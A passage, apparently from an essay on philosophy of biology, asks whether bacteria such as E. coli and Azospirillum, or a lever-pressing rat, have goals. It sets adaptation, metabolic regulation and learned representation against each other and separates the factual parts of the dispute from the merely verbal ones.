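| The individual carries on, and only selection can change the behaviour | *E. coli* and the decoy | It is carrying out an adaptation |
| The individual stops because its metabolism no longer benefits | *Azospirillum brasilense*, when researchers block its digestion of an attractant | Its own condition regulates its behaviour |
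| The individual stops because it has learned that the outcome is no longer worth having | A rat that stops pressing the lever | It represents the outcome as a goal |

Freestone's thesis is compatible with every row of the table. The other positions make different predictions, at least if their supporters commit to what would count as a goal. Egbert suggests another way to look for the influence of metabolism in bacteria. In his simulations, how cells spread out depended on how well fed they had been. Researchers could test whether this is true of real bacteria by putting well-fed and starved cells in the same gradient.

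Some of the dispute is only about words. Freestone and Yudkowsky could agree on every fact about the *E. coli* cell, its ancestors and its future behaviour, and still disagree about whether to call self-perpetuation its goal. Okasha similarly argues that no behavioural experiment can distinguish an animal that really has intentions from one that behaves in every way as if it did.

Whether a bacterium's response depends on being fed is a factual question, because the answer determines whether the cell will keep swimming towards a decoy. Whether a replicator represents copying as its aim is also a factual question, because the answer affects whether it can change its methods when they stop producing copies.
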